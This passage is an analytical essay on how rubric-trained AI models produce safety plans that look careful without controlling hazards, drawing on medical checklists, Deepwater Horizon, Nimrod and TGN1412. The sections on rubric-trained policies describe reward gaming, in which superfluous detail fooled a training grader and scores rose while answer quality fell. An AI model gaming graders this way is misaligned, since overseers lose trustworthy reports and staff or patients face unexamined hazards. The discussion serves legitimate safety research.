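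In the edit test described earlier, naming an item raised the reward substantially, while dropping the main advice barely lowered it. The researchers also tried adding a recommendation for a high-risk medical test that the patient didn't need. The reward rose by 0.3, which is within the noise. No criterion forbade the test, so the recommendation wasn't penalized. The firm's ten-item safety rubric has the same gap. A plan could add an unnecessary full-scale run "to confirm the results", exposing staff to the hazard a second time, without losing a point.

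Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, about three times as much as merely naming an item. An additive rubric does reward substance, but neither kind of addition makes up for a missing decision.

### How much depends on the judge

Language models also did the judging in this study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both coverage and appropriateness, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of physicians on a public set of graded answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.62 against individual physicians' labels, and the average physician scored 0.65. The model and the physicians both scored 0.65 on emergency referrals, but the model did worse on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57. It is therefore a fair substitute for a physician on most of these criteria, though physicians disagree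 with one another fairly often.

The results look better when the judge is related to the training verifier. Where DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that an answer failed one of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the verifier's model family passed it about a quarter of the time before training and nearly half the time after. The related judge still recorded a loss of appropriateness, but a smaller one. A laboratory that checks its plans with a model from the same family as the one used to train the planner will probably miss some of the damage.

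The researchers also asked two judges which answer in each pair was better, without giving them a rubric. The table shows the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model, alongside the change in appropriateness from a separate test on 200 prompts per field.

| Field | Change in appropriateness | Untrained preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
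|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, which strongly supports the main result. The results for writing were clearly the opposite, so training on an additive rubric doesn't always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves open why writing improved.

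In science, one judge almost never preferred the untrained model and the other nearly always did, so the conclusion depends on which judge one believes. Research plans are probably more like science answers than medical advice, but a safety section made of standard precautions may be closer to medical advice, where mentioning something is often enough to meet a criterion. Nobody has tested which comparison is right.

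The untrained model isn't a good standard to return to, either. According to the paper, it scored well on appropriateness by giving conservative answers that failed most of the coverage criteria. A research plan could likewise be harmless by proposing very little.

The two medical studies report the same result but explain it differently. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to rubrics that omit important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mostly to adding up the points. A safety rubric can easily have both faults.

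### Research plans trained on rubrics

Goel and colleagues studied plans directly, and their results are more encouraging. The research goals came from the same published papers as the rubrics. One language model, Llama-4-Maverick, picked out from each paper up to three insights that the research had depended on. For each insight, it described the problem as it stood before the researchers solved it and wrote a short reference solution to go with the rubric. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, kept the best example from each paper. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals.

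One goal was to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when learning to use software tools. A rubric item for it required the method to prevent overfitting by deciding when to stop revising. The goal didn't mention this, so a planner had to think of it independently, which makes the item a much better test of planning than checking for a heading.

The policy was Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans by the seven guidelines mentioned earlier, which set these conditions for each part of a plan:

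- it handles all the criteria in the item;
- it gives a detailed, specific solution;
- it has no overlooked flaws;
- it has a well-justified rationale;
- it is efficient in cost and effort;
- it raises no ethical issues;
- it is consistent with the rest of the plan.

The researchers found that models small enough to run on their own machines often graded too leniently. Making the grader list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it made the grader stricter and brought its grading closer to that of larger models.

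Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans at the 70% rate mentioned earlier. That figure is a share of goals in the abstract but a share of individual judgements in the results section. Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won on 31 goals and lost on 2. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 with training.

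Some of the experts' more detailed answers concern the substance of the plans. The experts judged the trained model's plans sounder in 72.5% of comparisons, where soundness meant a more thorough investigation that checks for confounding factors and competing explanations. This is evidence against the view that rubric training can only teach a model to look careful, since learning to look for other explanations of results is close to learning hazard analysis. The trained model's plans did less well on feasibility, winning 36.4% of comparisons, and on being clear to execute, winning 43.7%. Both results suggest that training added unnecessary steps to the plans.

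The experts' grades on individual rubric items give less reason to trust human review. The experts marked 79.8% of items as satisfied in the trained plans and 73.8% in the untrained ones, but Goel and colleagues noticed that they tended to credit an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. Frontier models were much stricter. They agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts said a plan failed an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts said it met one. The models may have been too harsh, but if specialists with 45 minutes to spend give credit for addressing a topic, a busy safety committee with a checklist may well do the same.

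### When the graders parted ways

Goel and colleagues also had Claude-4-Sonnet grade the plans during training, but didn't use its scores as a reward. Both graders' overall scores rose for about 120 steps, after which only the training grader's kept rising. Their scores for whether plans were detailed and specific diverged after about step 140. The researchers read plans from different stages and found more superfluous details in later ones, which they suspected were fooling the training grader. On cost and effort, the training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less and less efficient.

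This is the closest any of the three studies comes to showing theater develop in research plans. The added detail made a plan look more thorough to the model rewarding it. The researchers therefore used the plan-writing model from step 100, before the graders diverged, and the experts' 70% preference applies to that version. The study had no expert comparison for a later one.

Stopping training in time required a stronger grader than the one used in training. A stronger grader is easy to find for a 30-billion-parameter model. Goel and colleagues point out that a developer training a frontier model has no stronger model to use and would need human experts, whose habit of crediting items that a plan merely addresses could then become a problem.

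### The closest thing to a safety score

Two of the seven guidelines bear on safety. For one of them, "no ethical issues", the grader had to consider whether part of a plan could have any negative consequences. The trained machine-learning, medical and general science models scored about the same on this guideline as the untrained model. We can learn very little from this, because nearly every plan passed. Pairs of frontier judges agreed on the guideline about 90% to 95% of the time, but two judges who each passed 95% of plans at random would also agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.18 to 0.25, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

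"No overlooked flaws" is the more useful guideline for caution theater, since a hazard the planner missed is an overlooked flaw. The judges had difficulty agreeing on it, with a kappa of 0.20 to 0.34, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 for whether a plan handled everything a rubric item asked for. The lowest kappa came from two judges reading medical research plans, who agreed on 57.5% of cases. Frontier models are fairly consistent when checking whether a plan includes something, but much less consistent when looking for its flaws.

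The judges also disagreed when they compared whole medical plans. Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained model's plan in 69.1% of comparisons and GPT-5-Thinking in 60.7%, but Claude-4-Sonnet preferred it in only 28.5%. Claude-4-Sonnet had matched the experts' majority preference only half the time on machine-learning plans, so its disagreement may not mean much. No medical researchers read these plans to settle the question, even though a hazard missed in a medical plan could hurt a patient.

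## Checklists and safety documents that leave risks unexamined

None of these training studies checked whether anyone was hurt when a plan was carried out in the laboratory. That kind of evidence comes from documents written by people. Hospitals, oil companies and aircraft makers have used checklists and safety documents for decades, and researchers and accident investigators have often compared them with what happened afterwards.

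### What makes a checklist item work

A checklist item reduces risk if it names a specific action, someone performs that action, and the action addresses a known way the work can fail. For one item on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, the team confirms that the patient received preventive antibiotics within 60 minutes before the first cut. Someone has to give the drug before the team can confirm this, and the drug helps prevent wound infections.

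Suppose the firm with the 1,000-litre vessel adds the item "cooling checked before start-up". An operator in a hurry might tick it without checking. A careful operator might open the valve, see water flowing through the cooling jacket and tick the item honestly. But flowing water doesn't show that the jacket can remove heat as fast as 1,000 litres of the mixture will produce it.

Someone grading a plan knows even less than someone reading a completed checklist, because nobody has performed any of the actions yet. A grader who doesn't know the hazard can see only that the plan lists those actions.

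### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in a whole province

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the 19-item checklist in eight cities, including Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Hospitals throughout Ontario adopted checklists after the province decided to publish each hospital's compliance. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months at each hospital before the checklist with three months after it.

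| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Recorded compliance | Six selected safety steps all done for 34.2% of patients before, 56.7% after | Checklist reportedly used in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

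Both changes in the pilot hospitals were statistically significant, but neither change in Ontario was. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives there, but it didn't come close to halving the death rate.

Although the hospitals with the better results recorded much lower compliance, the two figures in the last row of the table measure different things. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff had performed particular actions, such as counting the sponges. In Ontario, each hospital typically had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

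The pilot study also suggests how a checklist might help. At one hospital, correct use of preventive antibiotics rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Other practices changed there too, but giving antibiotics on time is a plausible reason for the drop. Three of the eight hospitals had to change where staff gave antibiotics, because delays were common on the wards and ticking a form would not have prevented them.

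At another hospital, staff performed all six safety steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after it, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The benefit might have come from the team introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, or staff may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

### Completion on paper and in the operating room

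The obvious explanation for the Ontario result is that teams recorded checklists as complete without doing everything on them. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that a children's hospital recorded full compliance with the checks before the first cut, but observers typically saw only about four of the 13 items performed. Levy and colleagues attributed the gap to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

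Other researchers have seen similar gaps. Hospitals in Colorado described checklists as standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) found shortcomings in compliance when trained staff recorded 854 observations at ten of the hospitals (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* describes a paediatric service in Texas that, before the interventions, used the checklist at acceptable rates but adhered poorly to the full set of checks.

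*Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist*, an account of a British pilot programme, describes how this can happen among well-meaning people. As teams got used to the checklist, they went through it faster and shortened items to one-word cues such as "antibiotics". One team recited the list from memory and sometimes left items out. Some teams used the checklist to exchange important information about the patient, while others treated it as a "tick box" exercise.

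Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. The Hospitalist reported his remarks under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which is the same objection. Urbach and colleagues also considered it, citing a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations and the odds of death fell only for those patients. But they warned that selection probably explains much of that difference. A team rushing to save a dying patient has less time for a checklist, so incomplete checklists can be associated with deaths without causing them.

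Nobody in the Ontario study watched the operations, so poor adherence there remains a guess, and there are several rival explanations:

- **The early results may have been too optimistic.** Haynes and colleagues compared hospitals before and after the checklist, without a control group. Urbach and colleagues pointed out that by 2014 no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked, and that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.
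- **Ontario's patients faced less risk.** About 61% of the operations there were day cases. But deaths among patients who stayed in hospital also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%.
- **Training may have done much of the work.** Apart from the pilot study, most studies with large effects combined the checklist with team training or with a wider set of checks. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals used some special programme to introduce the checklist, but the province required no formal team training.
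- **The data may have missed improvements.** Administrative records are a poor way to count complications, though they are more reliable for deaths.

The researchers' haste is a less convincing explanation, because longer and shorter periods gave similar results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. The evidence that completion records can overstate what teams do is stronger than the evidence about how many lives a well-used checklist saves. The gap between records and practice matters more to an overseer of research plans, because a safety rubric also produces a record of completion.

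### Plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control

A surgical checklist deals with problems that surgeons have seen many times, but organisations also have to write plans for events they have rarely or never managed. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied such plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999), including plans for civil defence in a nuclear war, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station, and cleaning up large oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents". They reassure regulators and the public that an organisation can control a danger when it has little experience to support the claim.

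According to Clarke, planners often do this by comparing the unfamiliar event to a familiar one. A nuclear evacuation looks more manageable when planners liken it to a hurricane evacuation. The plan for the 1,000-litre vessel makes a similar comparison when it offers ten runs at 1 litre as preparation. Clarke didn't assume that the planners were lying, and many of them may have believed what they wrote.

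BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico became a well-known example after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010, which killed 11 people and sank the drilling rig. In June, the Associated Press reported that the plan listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife. No walruses live there, so the list presumably came from a plan for colder waters. The plan also listed as an expert a scientist who had died in 2005, several years before BP submitted it. Edward Markey, a US representative, told a hearing the same month that three other oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses.

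Listing walruses in the plan did no damage, but it showed that nobody had read that part with the Gulf in mind. A language model would probably list the right animals, since local wildlife is easy to look up. Its plan could still fail to establish whether the available ships and booms could contain a large spill, and the reviewer would no longer have an obvious error as a clue.

Original and technically demanding work can miss the hazard too. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a risk assessment of the rig's blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well. The assessment of its control system alone took 472 pages. Investigators later concluded that the preventer failed because the drill pipe had buckled, which made it hard to cut. The assessment hadn't considered this, and most analyses of similar equipment probably hadn't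 either.

### A safety case for an aircraft that people already thought was safe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that this safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching hot pipework, which a careful one would have exposed.

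The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case mostly assumed that the aircraft was safe, since the type had flown for over thirty years. The Nimrod Review found that this assumption had turned the work into a paperwork exercise. A large share of the listed hazards were still marked "open" or "unclassified" when the contractor presented the task as complete.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling these documents "risk cases" instead of "safety cases". Rae and Alexander think that renaming an established practice would cause confusion, but agree that the wording affects what people look for. A person asked to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to collect reassuring evidence. Similarly, a planner given the rubric item "describes adequate cooling" will tend to describe the cooling, but would have to think about failure if the item were "states the conditions under which the cooling would fail".

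Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae develop this criticism in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022), which examines how written safety documents, such as plans and procedures, can reduce safety. They can do this when writing them takes the place of removing the risk. If the firm has no plan for the vessel, a manager is likely to ask about safety before the first run, but a thick, signed plan may lead the manager to assume that someone has already asked.

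The firm still has reason to write things down, because without a written plan nobody outside the team could have checked the heat balance.

### Probative value

Rae and Alexander call this failure "probative blindness". A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They apply the term to particular activities, not to techniques or organisations, so a kind of test that is informative on one occasion can be probatively blind on another.

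They also distinguish three purposes of safety work. "Ensurance" means changing a design to make it safer, "assessment" means finding out how safe it is, and "assurance" means demonstrating its safety to others. One activity often has to serve for both assessment and assurance, which becomes a problem when the people involved care only about demonstrating safety and forget that the activity could find a danger.

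Probative value is the capacity of a test or review to come out differently if the hazard is real. A little arithmetic shows why this matters more than the number of plans that pass. Suppose one in five of the firm's plans contains an uncontrolled hazard, and a review passes 90% of the sound plans. The chance that a plan is hazardous even though it passed is

P(hazard | pass) = (0.2 × q) / (0.2 × q + 0.8 × 0.9)

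where q is the share of hazardous plans that pass. If the review also passes 90% of those, the chance after a pass is still 20%, so the firm has learned nothing. If the review passes only 30% of them, the chance drops to about 8%.

Inspections of the Boeing 787's batteries gave almost no evidence that the batteries were safe. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s failed after a short circuit in one cell caused thermal runaway that spread to other cells. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had examined every battery with a CT scanner to look for debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and had rejected less than 1% of them. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries that had been in service, they found many defects and variations.

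GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. This test could have come out badly, so it provided some evidence, but it was the only documented test behind the company's conclusion that a short circuit wouldn't spread or start a fire. Thales, which designed the battery system, used that conclusion in its risk assessment. Boeing then used Thales's assessment, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The number of reviewers made the conclusion look much better supported than it was, because none of them had found the problem with the assumption. The same thing could happen if a laboratory gave a research plan to four AI graders and they all accepted the same untested sentence about cooling.

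People can also ignore a test that gives the right warning. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the crew tested the cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. A subsequent rise would indicate a leak, and the pressure rose every time. The crew attributed this to the surrounding pipe, then ran a different version of the test, which they interpreted as a pass. Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a favourable answer. A laboratory does much the same when it resubmits a rejected plan until one verifier accepts it.

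Sometimes a safety document leaves out hazards that people have already raised. In 2009, the Australian government set up a home insulation programme that brought many inexperienced installers into the trade. Industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. Officials had also discussed training and workplace safety, but after several risk workshops, the final risk register left these topics out. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples. The consultants who had run a workshop later said they weren't experts in the risks and had relied on the department, which said it had relied on them.

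That case is especially relevant to AI-written plans. A scientist may assume that the model has checked the heat balance because it was trained on the literature, while the developer assumes that the scientist will. The plan can then get past both of them without anyone doing the calculation.

Rae and Alexander chose four well-documented failures and didn't compare them with projects that went well, so their study can't show how common probative blindness is or how often it leads to an accident. They present their claims about its causes as hypotheses and stress that they could recognise its mechanisms only in hindsight.

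One of their criteria is that the activity leaves the organisation's beliefs unchanged, but a good test of a sound vessel will often do the same if the firm is already confident. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the result would have been different if the hazard had been real. A firm can ask that before the experiment, whereas its beliefs can only be compared with accidents afterwards.

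### How an AI author differs

The cases above all involved human authors, so they support conclusions about AI only by analogy. The closest similarity is in the incentives. A company wants its spill plan approved, and training makes a model more likely to write plans that score well, but neither the approval nor the score depends directly on whether the precautions would work.

Rae and Alexander suggest that safety work stops detecting problems when success means not finding them, and a safety rubric can accidentally cause this. Suppose the policy works out that the 1,000-litre vessel can't shed the heat and recommends against the run until the firm has redesigned the cooling. That plan earns item 9 because it names the hazard. But it can't show that a precaution handles the hazard, and it may omit the pilot runs, monitoring and waste disposal because there is nothing yet to run. It could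 score 1 out of 10 even though it is the most useful advice the firm could get.

An AI author also gets far more practice at pleasing its graders. An oil company may write a spill plan once every few years and receive a few comments, while a model in training receives thousands of scores. This can make a once-informative criterion useless. Suppose half of a firm's plans contain a proper heat analysis, and 80% of those include an incident log, compared with 30% of the others. A log then raises the chance that a plan contains the analysis from 50% to about 73%, because careful planners tend to do both. If training under the same rubric rewards logs until every plan has one, the chance goes back to 50%, and the grader can no longer use logs to identify the plans that contain the analysis.

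People who write safety documents have reasons to care about more than getting them approved. If a vessel overheats, their company can face lawsuits and fines, and its engineers may be standing nearby. A language model faces none of these consequences. Developers can try to train it to care about safety, but if they use the same rubric that decides approval, they will still be rewarding it for getting documents approved.

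People on site also know things that never reach the document, and this sometimes makes up for bad paperwork. A surgeon may give antibiotics on time whether or not anyone reads out the checklist, and an experienced operator may notice that a cooling jacket looks too small. A model has only the site information in its brief and other inputs, so it can't fill the gaps. The operator can still step in, but may be less likely to if the plan looks thorough.

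AI-written plans are easier to examine in one respect. Within minutes, a laboratory can have a model write a plan again from scratch for a different hazard, with no memory of the earlier version, and can compare the drafts to see whether the precautions change. Nobody could have asked BP to rewrite its spill plan this way for a sea with different wildlife.

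## Pilot phases that cannot reveal the hazard

The scale-up plan earns a point for its pilot phase of ten 1-litre runs. A pilot's value as evidence depends on how likely it is to go wrong if the hazard is real. That likelihood depends on the number of runs and on how often the hazard would cause problems under the pilot's conditions.

### The rule of three

Suppose every run has the same probability p of an accident, and no run affects another. The probability that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest accident rate that a clean series leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

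(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean series of length n would happen less than about 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound and the formula the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed such cases in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule when they read about a complication rate of zero, or when an operation hasn't yet gone badly wrong in their own hands.

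After thirty clean runs, the accident rate could therefore still be as high as about 10% per run. At that rate, a firm that makes one batch a week would have about five accidents a year.

The same reasoning gives the chance that a pilot will show a hazard at least once, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Runs | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10 hazard | 1-in-100 | 1-in-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
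| 10 | 26% | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

A pilot of 30 runs would miss a hazard that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs about 97% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 runs, or more than eight years at one run a day.

Using the upper bound as an estimate of the accident rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one procedure has had no accidents in 30 runs and another has had three in 100. Their upper bounds are about 10% and 8%, so a manager who compared only the bounds would choose the procedure with three accidents. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen for caution can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and so recommends combining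 the data with whatever else is known about the risk.

Prior knowledge also affects how much researchers can learn from a small pilot. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes two hypothetical researchers about to test a drug in people for the first time. Jones is certain that 0.9% of people will have a serious side effect. Smith is 99% sure that the rate is only 0.1%, but sees a 1% chance that it is 80%. Both put the first volunteer's risk at about 0.9%, because Smith's two possibilities average to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.009. If that volunteer has a serious side effect, Jones's forecast for the next one stays at 0.9%, while Smith's rises to 71%.

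Smith also learns from a good result, because one healthy volunteer lowers the probability that the drug is the dangerous kind from 1% to about 0.2%. Small pilots are good at detecting hazards that would occur most of the time, provided those hazards can appear in the pilot.

### When more runs do not help

The rule of three assumes that the pilot resembles the work that follows. Suppose the accident rate in the pilot is only a fraction v of the rate p in real use. A pilot with n clean runs then limits v × p to 3/n, so the upper bound on p is 3/(n × v). With 30 runs and v at one tenth, this bound is 100%, and the clean pilot has ruled out almost nothing. If v is zero, the pilot gives no information about p, however many runs it includes.

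**The ten runs at 1 litre cannot reveal the hazard because it appears only at full scale.** The heat a wall removes is proportional to its area and to the temperature gap between the mixture and the coolant. Suppose the mixture gives off 20 watts per litre, and each square metre of wall removes 300 watts per degree of gap. For the closed cylinder described earlier, with its whole surface cooled, a larger vessel needs a larger gap.

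| Vessel | Wall per litre | Temperature gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 554 cm² | 1.2 °C |
| 10 litres | 257 cm² | 2.6 °C |
| 100 litres | 119 cm² | 5.6 °C |
| 1,000 litres | 55 cm² | 12.0 °C |

If the firm can keep its coolant only 10 degrees below the temperature the reaction needs, the large vessel will overheat, but the small one won't, whether the firm runs it ten times or 3,000.

The firm could still learn about the hazard from small vessels if it took the right measurements. A single 1-litre run that records how much heat the mixture gives off would supply the figure for the calculation above. Runs at 10 and 100 litres would also help. Neither would overheat, but the necessary gap roughly doubles at each step, and a planner who noticed this would expect trouble at 1,000 litres.

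**The hazard takes longer to appear than the pilot lasts.** Suppose minerals from the cooling water build up inside the jacket, and after 200 batches the wall removes heat only half as well. Ten runs in a fortnight on clean equipment can't show this. Testing a hundred clean vessels wouldn't show it either, because none of them would have run enough batches. The firm would have to wait for the deposits to build up, or coat a jacket with them on purpose.

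**The hazard affects people or settings that the pilot leaves out.** Suppose a drug harms one in ten people with kidney disease and nobody else. A trial that excludes those patients cannot reveal the harm. If 5% of future patients have the disease and the trial includes them in that proportion, the overall rate of harm is 0.5%, and a trial of 30 volunteers has about a 14% chance of revealing it. Thirty volunteers who all had kidney disease would reveal it about 96% of the time, but the trial would expose the people most likely to be hurt. A pilot of equipment has the same problem when the chemists who designed a synthesis run the pilot and a night shift runs the plant.

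### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, a drug trial in London went badly wrong after animal tests that could not have shown the danger. The German company TeGenero hoped the drug, an antibody called TGN1412, would treat rheumatoid arthritis and a type of leukaemia. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a molecule on the white blood cells called T cells, which direct much of the immune response. Most antibodies to CD28 activate a T cell only if the cell also receives a signal through another receptor, but TGN1412 can do so without that second signal. In rodents, it mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system.

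The protocol contained many visible precautions. The starting dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had received without any sign of illness. Later groups would receive higher doses, but only after at least 14 days of observation and approval from a safety board. Each group of eight included two people on placebo. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and an ethics committee both approved the trial. The committee had asked for an immunologist to review the toxicology.

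A letter to the committee, written on TeGenero's notepaper, named the hazard as cytokine release syndrome, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory signals called cytokines. It described the risk as low but not completely excluded. TeGenero's brochure for investigators called for "appropriate counter-measures" without specifying any. These documents would probably have earned the point for naming the hazard on a rubric like the firm's.

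The contract research company Parexel began the infusions at 8 a.m. on 13 March, in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital, and gave them ten minutes apart. The sixth man to receive the drug got it at 9 a.m. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and that all six had muscle pain in the lower back. By those timings, only the first man could have had symptoms when the sixth received the drug, and the others looked well because the reaction had not had time to start.

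Within 12 to 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. The two men on placebo were unharmed.

The monitoring was also too slow. The protocol called for cytokine samples one and four hours after each dose, but an outside laboratory was to analyse them, and the doctors didn't have the results while the men were deteriorating.

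The Royal Statistical Society found no compelling reason for treating the volunteers so close together, apart from speed, cost, convenience and more uniform measurements of the drug in the blood. It also found that the mock applications showing companies what regulators expected omitted both the interval between volunteers and the delay before laboratory results. The TGN1412 protocol appeared to meet the standard these applications set, and the MHRA's medical assessor hadn't questioned the interval.

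An MHRA spokesperson said in the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* that dosing everyone within two hours had appeared reasonable because the dose was so much lower than in the animal studies. If so, the low dose and the short intervals both relied on monkeys being a good guide to people, and the trial had no other safeguard when that assumption failed.

### Why the animal tests came out clean

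Investigators first suspected contamination or a dosing error, but the drug was pure and Parexel had followed the protocol. Scientists then repeated the standard safety tests with drug left over from the trial. The monkeys stayed well again, and human white blood cells in the laboratory still released no inflammatory cytokines. TeGenero could have repeated these tests many times, becoming more confident each time, without detecting the hazard.

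When researchers changed the test by fixing the antibody to a plastic surface before adding human cells, instead of letting it float in the liquid, the cells released the cytokines. In the body, neighbouring cells may hold the antibody in place in a similar way.

Work on monkey cells explained the other clean result. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (Waibler, Sender and colleagues, 2008) reports that TGN1412 set off a long-lasting calcium signal in human T cells but not in those of cynomolgus monkeys, the species TeGenero had relied on. According to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, researchers proposed a probable mechanism only in 2010. Human effector memory T cells carry CD28 and release inflammatory cytokines when TGN1412 activates them, but the equivalent cells in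 these monkeys lack CD28. For this hazard, v was close to zero in monkeys at any dose.

The low dose was also less cautious than it looked. The official inquiry, the Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006), calculated that the dose would occupy about 86% to 91% of the CD28 molecules it could reach. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported direct measurements of about 45% to 80%. Even 45% is high for a first dose of a drug that activates T cells by itself.

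### What people could have known in 2006

According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew of the difference in effector memory cells in 2006, so TeGenero couldn't have looked it up. The plastic-surface test is also much easier to think of after six people have fallen ill. Peter Lachmann, the immunologist who wrote one chapter of the Royal Statistical Society's report, thought it possible but not certain that more extensive tests on mixtures of human cells would have given a warning.

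But there were reasons to doubt the monkey results before anyone knew the mechanism. In November 2005, the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that a drug can be so specific to its human target that it does little in test animals, and said this was true of most antibodies of this type. An earlier antibody that activated T cells, OKT3, had caused cytokine storms in patients. CD28 is present on most T cells, so it was surprising that TGN1412 would act mainly on the regulatory ones. Two cytokines had also risen in the monkeys, by about 9 times at 5 milligrams per kilogram and 18 times at 50. TeGenero's investigators gave this little weight because the animals weren't ill and two more worrying cytokines hadn't changed.

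It seems fair to excuse TeGenero for not predicting the reaction, but the timetable seems harder to excuse. Waiting between volunteers required no theory of how the drug might fail, and a standard textbook already recommended it.

The volunteers had even less information. The first version of their information sheet mentioned cytokine release. The ethics committee found the sheet too technical, and the final version left the term out.

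### What changed afterwards

From May 2006, the MHRA required extra expert advice before the first human trial of a new antibody or any other drug that acted on the immune system in a novel way. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that the official inquiry recommended giving the first dose in higher-risk trials to one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before treating anyone else. The inquiry also suggested that patients might sometimes be better first subjects than healthy volunteers. NIBSC, the British institute that investigated the drug, says its findings were pivotal to new European rules on first trials in people.

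The method for choosing a first dose also changed. TeGenero had taken the highest dose that did monkeys no observable harm and divided it. A presentation by Sims for the European Medicines Agency adds a second calculation, which starts from the smallest dose likely to have a biological effect in people. Developers estimate that dose from how strongly the drug binds to human cells and how much of it will reach them. This calculation might have exposed the problem with TGN1412 even though the monkeys were healthy.

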